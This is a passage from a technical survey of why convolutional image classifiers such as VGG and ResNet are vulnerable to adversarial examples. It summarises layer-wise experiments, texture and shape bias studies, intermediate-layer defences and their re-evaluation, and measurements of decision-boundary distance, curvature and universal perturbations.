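Comparing pretrained networks introduces differences other than depth, which no attack can remove. Juraev and colleagues list 48 layers for Inception V3 and 49 for Inception V4, yet their attacks succeeded on 73.3% of images for V3 and 48.6% for V4. The extra layer is unlikely to explain this gap, since V4 also has a different design. VGG networks have the same design at every depth, but Simonyan and Zisserman started their deeper networks with some of the trained layers of VGG-11. This may have made the original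 VGG-16 and VGG-19 more alike than two networks trained from scratch.

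## Experiments on single layers of the hierarchy

Comparing whole networks shows which one is harder to fool, but not which layers are responsible. VGG-13 is less robust than VGG-11 and has two extra early layers, which suggests that early layers matter. To test ideas like this, experimenters take a single trained network and measure what each layer discards, retrain some layers while keeping the rest fixed, or read the class from the middle of the network instead of the end.

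### Sensitivity to deformation and to noise

According to the argument from abstraction, later layers drop details that do not affect the class, such as the exact position of an object's parts. A photograph of a dog printed on a rubber sheet would still show a dog if the sheet were stretched slightly. Mathematicians call a smooth, reversible deformation of this kind a diffeomorphism.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared a network's response to such deformations with its response to random noise. They built each deformation from sine waves of random height and set the strength so that pixels near the centre moved by about one position. They then scaled the noise so that it changed the pixel values by the same ℓ2 length as a typical deformation. Their three measures are

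D = ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²

G = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²

R = D / G

where x and z are two test images, τx is the deformed version of x, and η is the noise. Each numerator and denominator is a median or mean over many images and perturbations. The function f can be the network's output or the output of any layer. If D is 0.01, deforming an image changes f by 1% of the squared distance between two unrelated images. If R is below 1, the network is less sensitive to deformation than to noise of the same size.

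Before training, R was close to 1. After training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, it generally fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks. It also fell steadily from layer to layer, which it did not do before training. R rose during training in a fully connected network. In LeNet, an early five-layer convolutional network, it fell below 1 only on CIFAR-10, to about 0.6. Networks therefore have to learn this part of abstraction, and some architectures fail to learn it.

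R fell partly because G, the sensitivity to noise, rose. When Petrini and colleagues trained on more images, sensitivity to noise always increased, while sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, including VGG networks, the test error was about 0.2√R, so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2% and an R of 0.25 to about 10%. Test error predicted R much better than depth did.

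The researchers think G rises because an accurate classifier has to change its output steeply near the decision boundary. But a steep output does not by itself bring the boundary closer to an image, because the distance also depends on the score margin. This may be why Galloway and colleagues found that deeper VGG networks classified noisy ImageNet photographs more accurately, even if noise moved their outputs further.

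### How VGG layers discard position

*How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) studies two ways layers can reduce R. In spatial pooling, a layer averages neighbouring positions within a channel, so a small shift hardly changes the result. A convolutional layer can do this without a separate pooling layer if the nine weights of its 3×3 filter are nearly equal. In channel pooling, a layer combines channels whose filters are altered copies of one another. If one channel responds to an edge and another to the same edge slightly rotated, their sum changes little when the edge rotates.

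To separate spatial from channel pooling, the researchers randomly permuted the connections between the channels of successive layers in trained VGG networks. This destroys channel pooling but leaves every filter intact. R would have fallen through the layers as before if the networks relied only on spatial pooling, and would have stayed flat if they relied only on channel pooling. It did neither, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, so VGG networks use both.

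Tomasini and colleagues located spatial pooling by decomposing each 3×3 filter into nine patterns, ranging from a constant to a rapid alternation between neighbouring positions. In VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, training shifted the filters of layers 2 to 6 towards the smoothest patterns, but not those of layers 1, 7 and 8. Permuting the channels had the most effect in these three layers, which fits the idea that they reduce R by combining channels. On ImageNet, the filters of every layer except the first became smooth. Batch normalisation had little effect on these patterns.

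A smooth filter largely cancels a change that alternates in sign from one position to the next, but it passes on a change that has the same sign across a neighbourhood, and an attacker can choose a change of that kind.

### Why noise builds up

Networks full of averaging filters become more sensitive to random noise, which Tomasini and colleagues traced to ReLU. Averaging normally suppresses noise because positive and negative values mostly cancel. If each noise value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 16 values has a typical size of 4 and the sum of 64 a typical size of 8. If ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, the remaining noise has a mean of about 0.4, so the sum of 16 values is about 6.4 on average and the sum of 64 about 25.5. Four times as many inputs then produce four times as much noise instead of twice as much.

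The effect was calculated for an artificial task in which every image is blank except for two bright pixels, and the class depends on whether the distance between them exceeds a set value. The images are one-dimensional for simplicity. Networks trained on this task learned nearly uniform filters in most layers, so calculating the effect only requires following a bright pixel through repeated averaging.

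Without strides, the pixel spreads into a bell curve. Its width A, the effective receptive field, grows as the square root of the number of layers. Leaving out constant factors:

- The curve is about A positions wide and 1/A high, so its squared length is A × (1/A)² = 1/A.
- A shift of one pixel changes the value at each position by the slope of the curve, about 1/A². The squared length of the change is A × (1/A²)² = 1/A³. Dividing by 1/A gives D ∝ 1/A².
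- Averaging leaves the positive mean of the rectified noise unchanged, so the squared length of the noise stays constant. Dividing by 1/A gives G ∝ A.

When the receptive field doubles, sensitivity to noise doubles, sensitivity to deformation falls to a quarter, and R falls to an eighth. A grows as the square root of the number of layers, so doubling A takes four times as many layers.

If each layer instead moves its filter by the filter's full width, every unit covers a separate patch of A pixels. A shift of one pixel matters only when a bright pixel crosses a patch border, which happens with probability proportional to 1/A. Doubling the receptive field then halves D instead of quartering it, while G still doubles. The trained networks matched both sets of predictions. VGG fits neither case exactly, since it combines convolutions of stride 1 with pooling of stride 2, and its pooling layers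 take the maximum instead of the sum.

These results concern random noise, and Tomasini and colleagues state that they studied typical perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Rectification makes noise add up by removing the negative values that would have cancelled the positive ones. This matters less for an attack, because an attacker can choose changes that add up from the start. In the artificial task, the accumulated noise also raises all positions by nearly the same amount, which need not push an image towards another class.

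The benefit of depth is clearer when the irrelevant detail is a choice between interchangeable parts. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) used artificial data in which objects consist of parts, parts consist of smaller parts, and each part has several equivalent versions. Deep networks learned layer by layer to treat the versions as the same, which shallow networks could not do. The deep networks therefore avoided the exponential growth in training data that high-dimensional problems usually require. This result supports the argument from abstraction, but only for variation that occurs in the training data, which may not include an attacker's changes.

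### Texture and local shape

The usual description of the feature hierarchy suggests that VGG recognises an object by assembling its parts into a shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images whose shape and texture point to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 mixed images covering 16 categories from pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. People and networks then classified the mixed images.

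Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 82.8% of VGG-16's matched the texture, the highest share of the four networks. The share that matched the shape was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 42.9% for AlexNet and 95.9% for people.

Related experiments suggest that local detail is enough to classify much of ImageNet. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit can use only a small patch of the image. With patches of 33×33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five for 86.4% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9×9 pixels, it was among the top five for 70.0%. Units in VGG-16 have a receptive field 40 pixels wide by the end of the third block, so a network can do well on ImageNet without combining parts over the larger areas that later blocks cover.

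Geirhos and colleagues also repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified 81% of the mixed images by their shape. It was also more accurate under most of the distortions they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, but less accurate on blurred images. The texture preference therefore came from the training images and is not inevitable with this architecture.

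Geirhos and colleagues tested distortions, not adversarial attacks, so their results don't establish a link to adversarial examples, although a small perturbation can alter fine texture more easily than the outline of a dog. Their ranking of networks also differs from the one that Su and colleagues found under attack. AlexNet comes first in both, but VGG-16 classified images by shape less often than ResNet-50, while the VGG networks took larger adversarial changes to fool than a 152-layer ResNet.

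In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that the original experiment exaggerated the difference between people and networks. The images that supplied texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer could reflect those cues. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

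They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To suppress texture, they smoothed the image while preserving its edges. To disrupt overall shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid. The table shows what share of its original accuracy a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept on the altered images.

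| What the researchers disrupted | Accuracy retained by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Overall shape | 83% |
| Texture | 80% |
| Local shape | 28% |

People kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so training again accounts for much of the difference. Burgert and colleagues, who did not test VGG, concluded that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. They mostly chose images that another ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the figures may not hold for harder images. The 6×6 grid also creates many artificial edges, which could lower a network's accuracy independently of any loss of shape.

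The two studies disagree about texture but agree that the overall arrangement of an object matters less to a conventionally trained network than one might expect. The BagNet results only partly fit this. They show that patches of 33 pixels contain enough information for good accuracy, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did badly when the researchers shuffled pieces about 37 pixels wide. A network may therefore use the overall arrangement even when it could classify the dataset well without it.

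A preference for shape may also contribute less to robustness than it first seemed. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on repainted images can improve robustness whether or not it increases the preference for shape, and that neither a preference for shape nor one for texture reliably predicts how well a network handles new kinds of images.

### Retraining part of a network

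Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, directly tested the role of layers in adversarial robustness. They divided VGG-11 and VGG-16, both with batch normalisation, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each, splitting each network where it reduces the size of its feature maps. In VGG, the modules are the five convolutional blocks and the final classifier.

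The procedure had three steps:

1. Train the whole network, either on clean images or on adversarial ones.
2. Choose a cut-off point, and reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights.
3. Retrain those modules with the other kind of training, while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

This gives four kinds of hybrid, depending on how the network was originally trained and which side of the cut-off is new. The researchers moved the cut-off through the network to see which modules had to come from adversarial training.

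For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, they trained with seven-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For the full ImageNet, they trained only ResNet-50, using a single-step attack from a random starting point and a budget of 4/255. They evaluated the networks with 200-step PGD, a reasonably strong test, but without restarts or AutoAttack. They acknowledged that stronger attacks exist, but they were interested in differences between layers rather than exact levels of robustness.

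On CIFAR-10, networks were robust only if their early modules had been adversarially trained. Adversarially retraining only the late modules did not help. Conversely, retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images destroyed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. In VGG-16, the first two blocks contain 4 of the 13 convolutional layers and less than 2% of the convolutional parameters.

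In a more detailed test on ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest single gain, and further gains accumulated until about the seventh layer. Siddiqui and Breuel also tried every combination of modules to check whether robustness depended on an early and a late module working together, but found no such pair.

The later modules mattered more for larger images. This was true on Imagenette, and on ImageNet the middle modules of ResNet-50 also mattered a lot, although the network was still not robust unless the first two were trained adversarially. The researchers suggested that objects cover more pixels in these images, so the network needs a larger receptive field to recognise them. VGG was designed for images of this size, so the CIFAR-10 results probably overstate how much its first two blocks matter on ImageNet.

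These experiments count against the strong version of the argument from abstraction. Even adversarial training could not make the late layers filter out what the early layers had let through. The results also fit the drop in robustness from VGG-11 to VGG-13.

Experiments on single layers show that a repair has to begin in the early layers, but they do not show that fragility arises only there. In the four-pixel example of Fawzi and colleagues, an image has a fragile feature, its brightness, and a robust one, the direction of its line. If the early layers pass on only the direction, the later layers have nothing fragile to use, but if they pass on only the brightness, no later layer can recover the direction. Early layers can therefore compensate for late ones, but not the reverse. Late layers may still amplify whatever change reaches them.

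Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the outputs of ResNet-50's layers for clean and attacked images. After conventional training, the two sets already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. The attacked images produced patterns that clean images do not, rather than the normal features of another class. After adversarial training, the sets largely overlapped at every stage. The researchers judged this from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, but three projection methods gave similar pictures.

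In another test, resetting early layers of a conventionally trained ResNet-50 to random values tended to make the network more robust, which the researchers took as evidence that susceptibility comes from training. The theorems on random networks are evidence against this conclusion, since they show that those networks have adversarial examples before any training. Resetting a layer may instead improve robustness because the layer then passes less of the attack to later layers.

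### A defence built on intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, followed attacked images through a 152-layer ResNet. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, adapted it to CIFAR-10, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's output to show which class can be read from that layer. They then attacked the whole network with a budget of 8/255 to make it predict a chosen wrong class.

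The attack had little effect on the probes until the last few layers, where the wrong class became likely. In the middle of the network, probes could still easily identify the original class. This is consistent with the differences that Siddiqui and Breuel found after the first block, because an attack can noticeably alter a layer's output while leaving enough evidence for a probe to identify the right class.

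However, the intermediate layers were vulnerable to direct attack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe on a particular layer, that probe's accuracy fell to zero. An attack on an early, middle or late layer mainly affected layers at a similar depth. The middle layers had withstood the original attack partly because it targeted a different part of the network.

They built a defence on this separation. If an attack that fools one layer does not fool the others, a combined vote should be harder to change. They used a voting rule called CrossMax because an ordinary average can give too much weight to one very confident layer. Suppose three layers give the following scores:

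| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 |
| Late, after an attack | 0 | 20 |

The average is 3 for dog and 7.7 for car, so the attacked layer determines the result. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves 0 and −3 in the first two rows and −20 and 0 in the last. It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which is 0 here. The median is now 0 for dog and −3 for car, so the prediction is dog. For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest value instead of the median.

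The defence also gave the network four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise and small random shifts. Without adversarial training, the best combination of several such networks reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) under the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised networks. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. AutoAttack also has no component designed for CrossMax.

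Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) designed attacks specifically for this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with its published code and found clear signs of gradient masking. The loss had many sharp spikes around an image, mostly because of the random changes to the input. They also altered the classifier so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. Using the original evaluation, they found only 60% of these examples.

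To get around the masking, they made adversarial images on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then tested those images on the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255. The steps listed below PGD are cumulative.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
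|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared, and the remaining 11% and 14% are only upper bounds. These are corrected results, because Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation that allowed changes larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind the highest published figures because the models' code was not public, and they did not test the version that adds adversarial training.

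Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also argued that a network should be robust if attacks on it produce recognisable pictures of the target class. Attacks on their defence produced such pictures, but the defence still failed in the re-evaluation. Attacks on robust networks often produce recognisable changes, but these changes do not show that a network is robust.

### Following an image from layer to layer

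Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, also used intermediate layers to recover the original class, but without changing how the network was trained. For each class, they averaged the features of the training images at every layer and called the sequence of averages the class's "feature path". The features of a clean image should stay close to the path of its own class, while those of an attacked image should start near one path and end near another.

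The method compares an image with each class path by measuring the angle between feature vectors. If the similarity to every path is below a threshold, it treats the image as adversarial and takes a vote among three middle layers, with each layer's vote going to the class with the nearest average. Otherwise, it uses the network's normal output.

On a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 4.9% to 46.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 80.0%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had similar clean accuracy, 78.5%, and 50.7% accuracy under attack. Sun and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that does not show in their final output.

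They attacked the underlying network, not the feature-path method, using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They also appear to have chosen the threshold and the three layers using the same attacked test images on which they reported accuracy, which would make the results too favourable.

They reported no attack designed against the complete method. Such an attack could change the middle-layer features as well as the final output, or keep the image's similarity to a wrong class above the threshold so that the method never uses the middle layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reduced the accuracy of individual layers to zero by attacking them directly, so an attack on the complete method would probably lower the 46.1% considerably.

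## Measurements of the decision boundary

Experiments on a network's layers show which ones pass on an attacker's change, but the label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary. Researchers have also directly measured how far this boundary lies from an image, in how many directions it is close, and how sharply it bends.

### Distance, curvature and slices

Researchers can't map the whole boundary because VGG-16's input space has too many dimensions, so they start from an image and search outwards. The shortest change that DeepFool or a similar attack can find gives an upper bound on the input margin. The direction of this change also shows which way the boundary faces at that point, because the shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle.

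To measure curvature there, researchers choose a direction v along the boundary and cut through the space with the plane that contains v and the shortest change. In that plane the boundary is a curve, and its curvature is

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇g‖)

where g is the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, ∇g is its gradient and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. With this choice of sign, κ is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. For the circle of radius 5 in the earlier two-dimensional example, H doubles every vector and ∇g has length 10, so κ = 2/10 = 1/5.

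A decision boundary in a d-dimensional input space has d − 1 perpendicular directions along it. The shape operator is a matrix that describes the boundary's curvature in all of them, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each boundary point and VGG-16 has 150,527, so researchers who study ImageNet networks usually estimate an average curvature from random directions.

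Curvature is harder to calculate in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear. Its Hessian H is zero almost everywhere, and the decision boundary bends only where its flat pieces meet. Researchers therefore either compare gradients at two nearby points or replace ReLU with a smooth function.

A two-dimensional slice through the input space shows true distances within its plane, whereas a projection can place distant points on top of each other. But a slice can easily miss the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a random plane through an image in d dimensions typically meets it about √(d/2) times as far away as the nearest point, which is 39 times as far for CIFAR-10 and 274 times for VGG-16. The same network can therefore look robust in a random slice and fragile in a slice that contains an adversarial direction.

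### Connected regions and a few curved directions

A deep network could divide the input space into many small, separate regions for each class. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, does this. They took two images with the same label and checked points along the straight line between them. If the line left the class region, they made the smallest change to its midpoint that brought it back into the region, then repeated the procedure on each half.

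They tried 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example from another class, and 1,000 in which one was altered random noise, and found a connecting path every time. The straight line between two photographs stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside it. The regions are therefore probably connected but not convex. This is evidence against isolated pockets, though a connected region can still have its boundary close to every image.

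The researchers then computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. A few directions were clearly curved, with more negative than positive curvature.

The strongly curved directions were similar from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected them from 100 training images and kept the 200 most common directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space. Noise within these 200 directions changed LeNet's labels far more often than equally strong noise outside them. The table shows how much of each change's length lay within the 200 directions.

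| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Differences between images usually have little component along the sensitive directions, which helps to explain why straight lines between photographs of the same class tend to stay in one region. The curved directions overlap with the adversarial ones but are not the same. At any one boundary point, the shortest adversarial change is perpendicular to the boundary, while curvature describes directions along it. The two sets overlap because a direction that runs along the boundary near one image can cross it near another.

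Fawzi and colleagues also used curvature to detect adversarial examples. An adversarial image that has barely crossed the boundary is on the other side of the same surface, so the average curvature has the opposite sign. For LeNet, the sign correctly identified 97% of clean images and 96% of adversarial ones. The paper gives clean images a negative average curvature in its text but a positive one in its table. Later measurements support the text.

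On ImageNet, the method recovered the original label of 92% of attacked images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. It became less accurate when the researchers made the changes to the images two or five times as large, so an attacker could avoid detection by moving the image further past the boundary.

### Universal perturbations

If many images share sensitive directions, a single perturbation might fool a network on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations by going through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the network's label for an image, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then brought the total back within the size limit. They repeated this until the perturbation fooled the network on the desired share of the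 images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) used 10,000 training images to compute a single perturbation for each network, then tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The perturbation was limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale or an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the ℓ2 norm of a typical image. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It was 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19 under the ℓ∞ limit, and 90.3% and 84.5% under the ℓ2 limit.

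The perturbations also worked on networks for which they were not designed. The table gives fooling rates with the ℓ∞ budget.

| Perturbation made on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
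| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Perturbations made on VGG-16 worked almost as well on VGG-19, and vice versa, so the three extra layers of VGG-19 made little difference. The VGG perturbations also fooled non-VGG networks more often than those networks' perturbations fooled VGG. Su and colleagues found the same asymmetry with attacks on individual images.

These figures are poor evidence about the effect of depth across architectures. CaffeNet, the shallowest network in the table, was the easiest to fool with a perturbation computed on the network itself, but ResNet-152 was easier to fool than either VGG network. The ranking also depends on the attack. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), the fooling rate under each network's own perturbation was 77.4% for VGG-16 and 40.9% for ResNet-50. The perturbation made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often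 than it fooled ResNet-50.

Stronger methods have since raised the rates. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that a method called SPGD fooled VGG-19 on 92.9% of images and ResNet-152 on 90.3%. With only 500 images to learn from, the rates were 65.5% and 18.9%. A low fooling rate may therefore show only that the attacker had a weak method or too few images.

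Training on universal perturbations gave limited protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the shallower VGG-F on ten of them, and the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round of retraining raised it to 80.0%. The network has many universal perturbations, so others can still fool it after it learns to resist ten.

### Why one change works on many images

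"Universal adversarial perturbations" (2016) attributes the existence of universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most images, to correlations between the directions the decision boundary faces near different images. A universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same length fooled it on only 10%. The researchers then collected the shortest adversarial changes for many images and found 100 directions that captured much of their variation. A random combination of these directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the network on 38% of images.

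*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) works out what this explanation implies if the boundary is flat. Suppose every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary and the shortest changes that reach it all lie in the same m dimensions. A random vector of length ρ in those dimensions typically has a component of ρ/√m along any one of these changes, so it needs a length of about √m to cross the boundary. Random noise over all d input dimensions needs a length of about √d. For VGG-16, √d is 388, while √m would be 10 if m were 100.

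This flat model has two weaknesses. In real networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, so the model predicts larger universal perturbations than attacks find. The model also predicts that a perturbation that moves one image across a flat boundary will move an image on the other side further from the boundary, so an attacker would often have to add the perturbation to some images and subtract it from others.

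If the decision boundary has positive curvature, meaning that it bends around an image, a move parallel to the nearest part of the boundary can still cross it. For example, suppose an image lies inside a circular boundary of radius 25, at distance 1 from it. Such a move reaches the boundary after √(25² − 24²) = 7 units in either direction, but would never reach a flat boundary. When the boundary bends around many images in the same direction, a single vector can therefore fool the network on all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which the required vector length falls as the shared curvature increases.

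They tested this explanation on LeNet with CIFAR-10. From 100 images, they computed the directions with the largest average positive curvature, and confirmed that the boundary also bent in those directions around unseen images. Random vectors within this small set of directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. This rate was comparable to that of the 2016 method, which needed at least 2,000 images, and better than that from using directions perpendicular to the boundary.

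The direct evidence for VGG-16 is a small set of slices through its decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a direction in which CaffeNet's boundary is positively curved and plotted VGG-16's boundary along it near several images. The boundary bent around the image in most of these slices, but was nearly flat in slices along random directions. This is consistent with universal perturbations transferring between networks, but it does not measure how common or strong the curvature is in VGG-16.

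The finding is compatible with the negative average curvature near images, because the average covers thousands of directions, and a few can be positively curved even when many others are flat or negatively curved.

### Margins along the features a network uses

If the boundary is close only in certain directions, the training data may determine which ones. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) first trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated two classes and the rest contained noise. The median margin, or distance to the boundary, was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when the attack was limited to the other 99 directions, in any combination.

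For real images, they divided changes by spatial frequency, from low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, to high frequencies, which alternate between neighbouring pixels. They then ran DeepFool within one frequency band at a time. LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones. DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 had more even margins across frequencies.

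To check whether the data caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely reversed, so the architecture alone could not have caused it. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. This network had large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original images was only about 3 points lower. The ordinary network classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly.

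These results support the view that a network places its boundary close to images along the features it uses to tell classes apart, but they do not imply that every useful feature has a small margin. In another artificial dataset, the classes alternated in widely spaced groups along one direction, and a narrow gap separated them along a second. Using the groups would have allowed a margin of 5. The network used them when the gap was very small, but switched to the narrow feature once the size of that feature passed 0.5. The network had enough capacity to learn either boundary, but the one it learned in these cases was simpler and had a smaller margin.

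Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that small changes to the training data can move the boundary in unexpected directions. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the attacks' energy was at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. The attacks seem to have made some high-frequency features unusable, so the network stopped relying on them.

### How distances change during training

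Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the decision boundary of deep neural networks*, measured the distance from images to the decision boundary at different stages of training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The boundary moved closer to the images as training continued, even after the error rate was low. Adversarial training appeared to prevent this.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported that accuracy under adversarial attack began to rise when they continued standard training long after a network had fitted its training images. They called this delayed robustness. In their explanation, the creases in the network's piecewise linear function move away from the training images late in training and collect near the decision boundary, which leaves the function smoother around the images.

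Both results can be correct if the boundary first moves closer to the images and moves away only after much longer training. Gradient masking, caused by very large class scores after long training, could also explain the difference. Measuring distances with an attack on the score gap, such as DeepFool, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Fifty directions around each image

Most of these studies look for one nearby boundary point per image, but Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for many in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They first searched for the shortest adversarial change, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50. Every change had to keep the pixel values within their valid range.

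They enforced this limit during the search because clipping invalid pixel values afterwards changes the direction of a perturbation. They used 100 MNIST images to check two earlier methods that clip afterwards, and found that none of the supposedly perpendicular pairs of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each trained in a standard and an adversarial version. The researchers chose 100 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly. The table gives estimated accuracy when an attacker may use only the first or only the tenth direction for each image. Lengths are in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

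| Length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

With standard training, a change of length 0.5 was enough to cross the decision boundary in all of the first ten directions for every image. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away in all ten, but changes of length 2 still crossed it.

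Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random combinations of these directions for each image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, which suggests that the boundary stays close throughout a large part of the space around the image. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or that the boundary comes close to the image only in narrow spikes.

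These distances probably make the boundary look somewhat closer than it is. The averages include only directions where the boundary point had valid pixel values, which could be as few as 40% of those sampled for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. In the other directions, the image reached the pixel limits before the boundary. An attacker can't use those directions, but leaving them out lowers the average distance.

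To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The switch had little effect on accuracy. They used 50 images and ten directions for each. The boundary had both positive and negative curvature at every point, and for the standard network the average curvature near images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues described in 2017. Curvature was stronger in the adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near adversarial examples.

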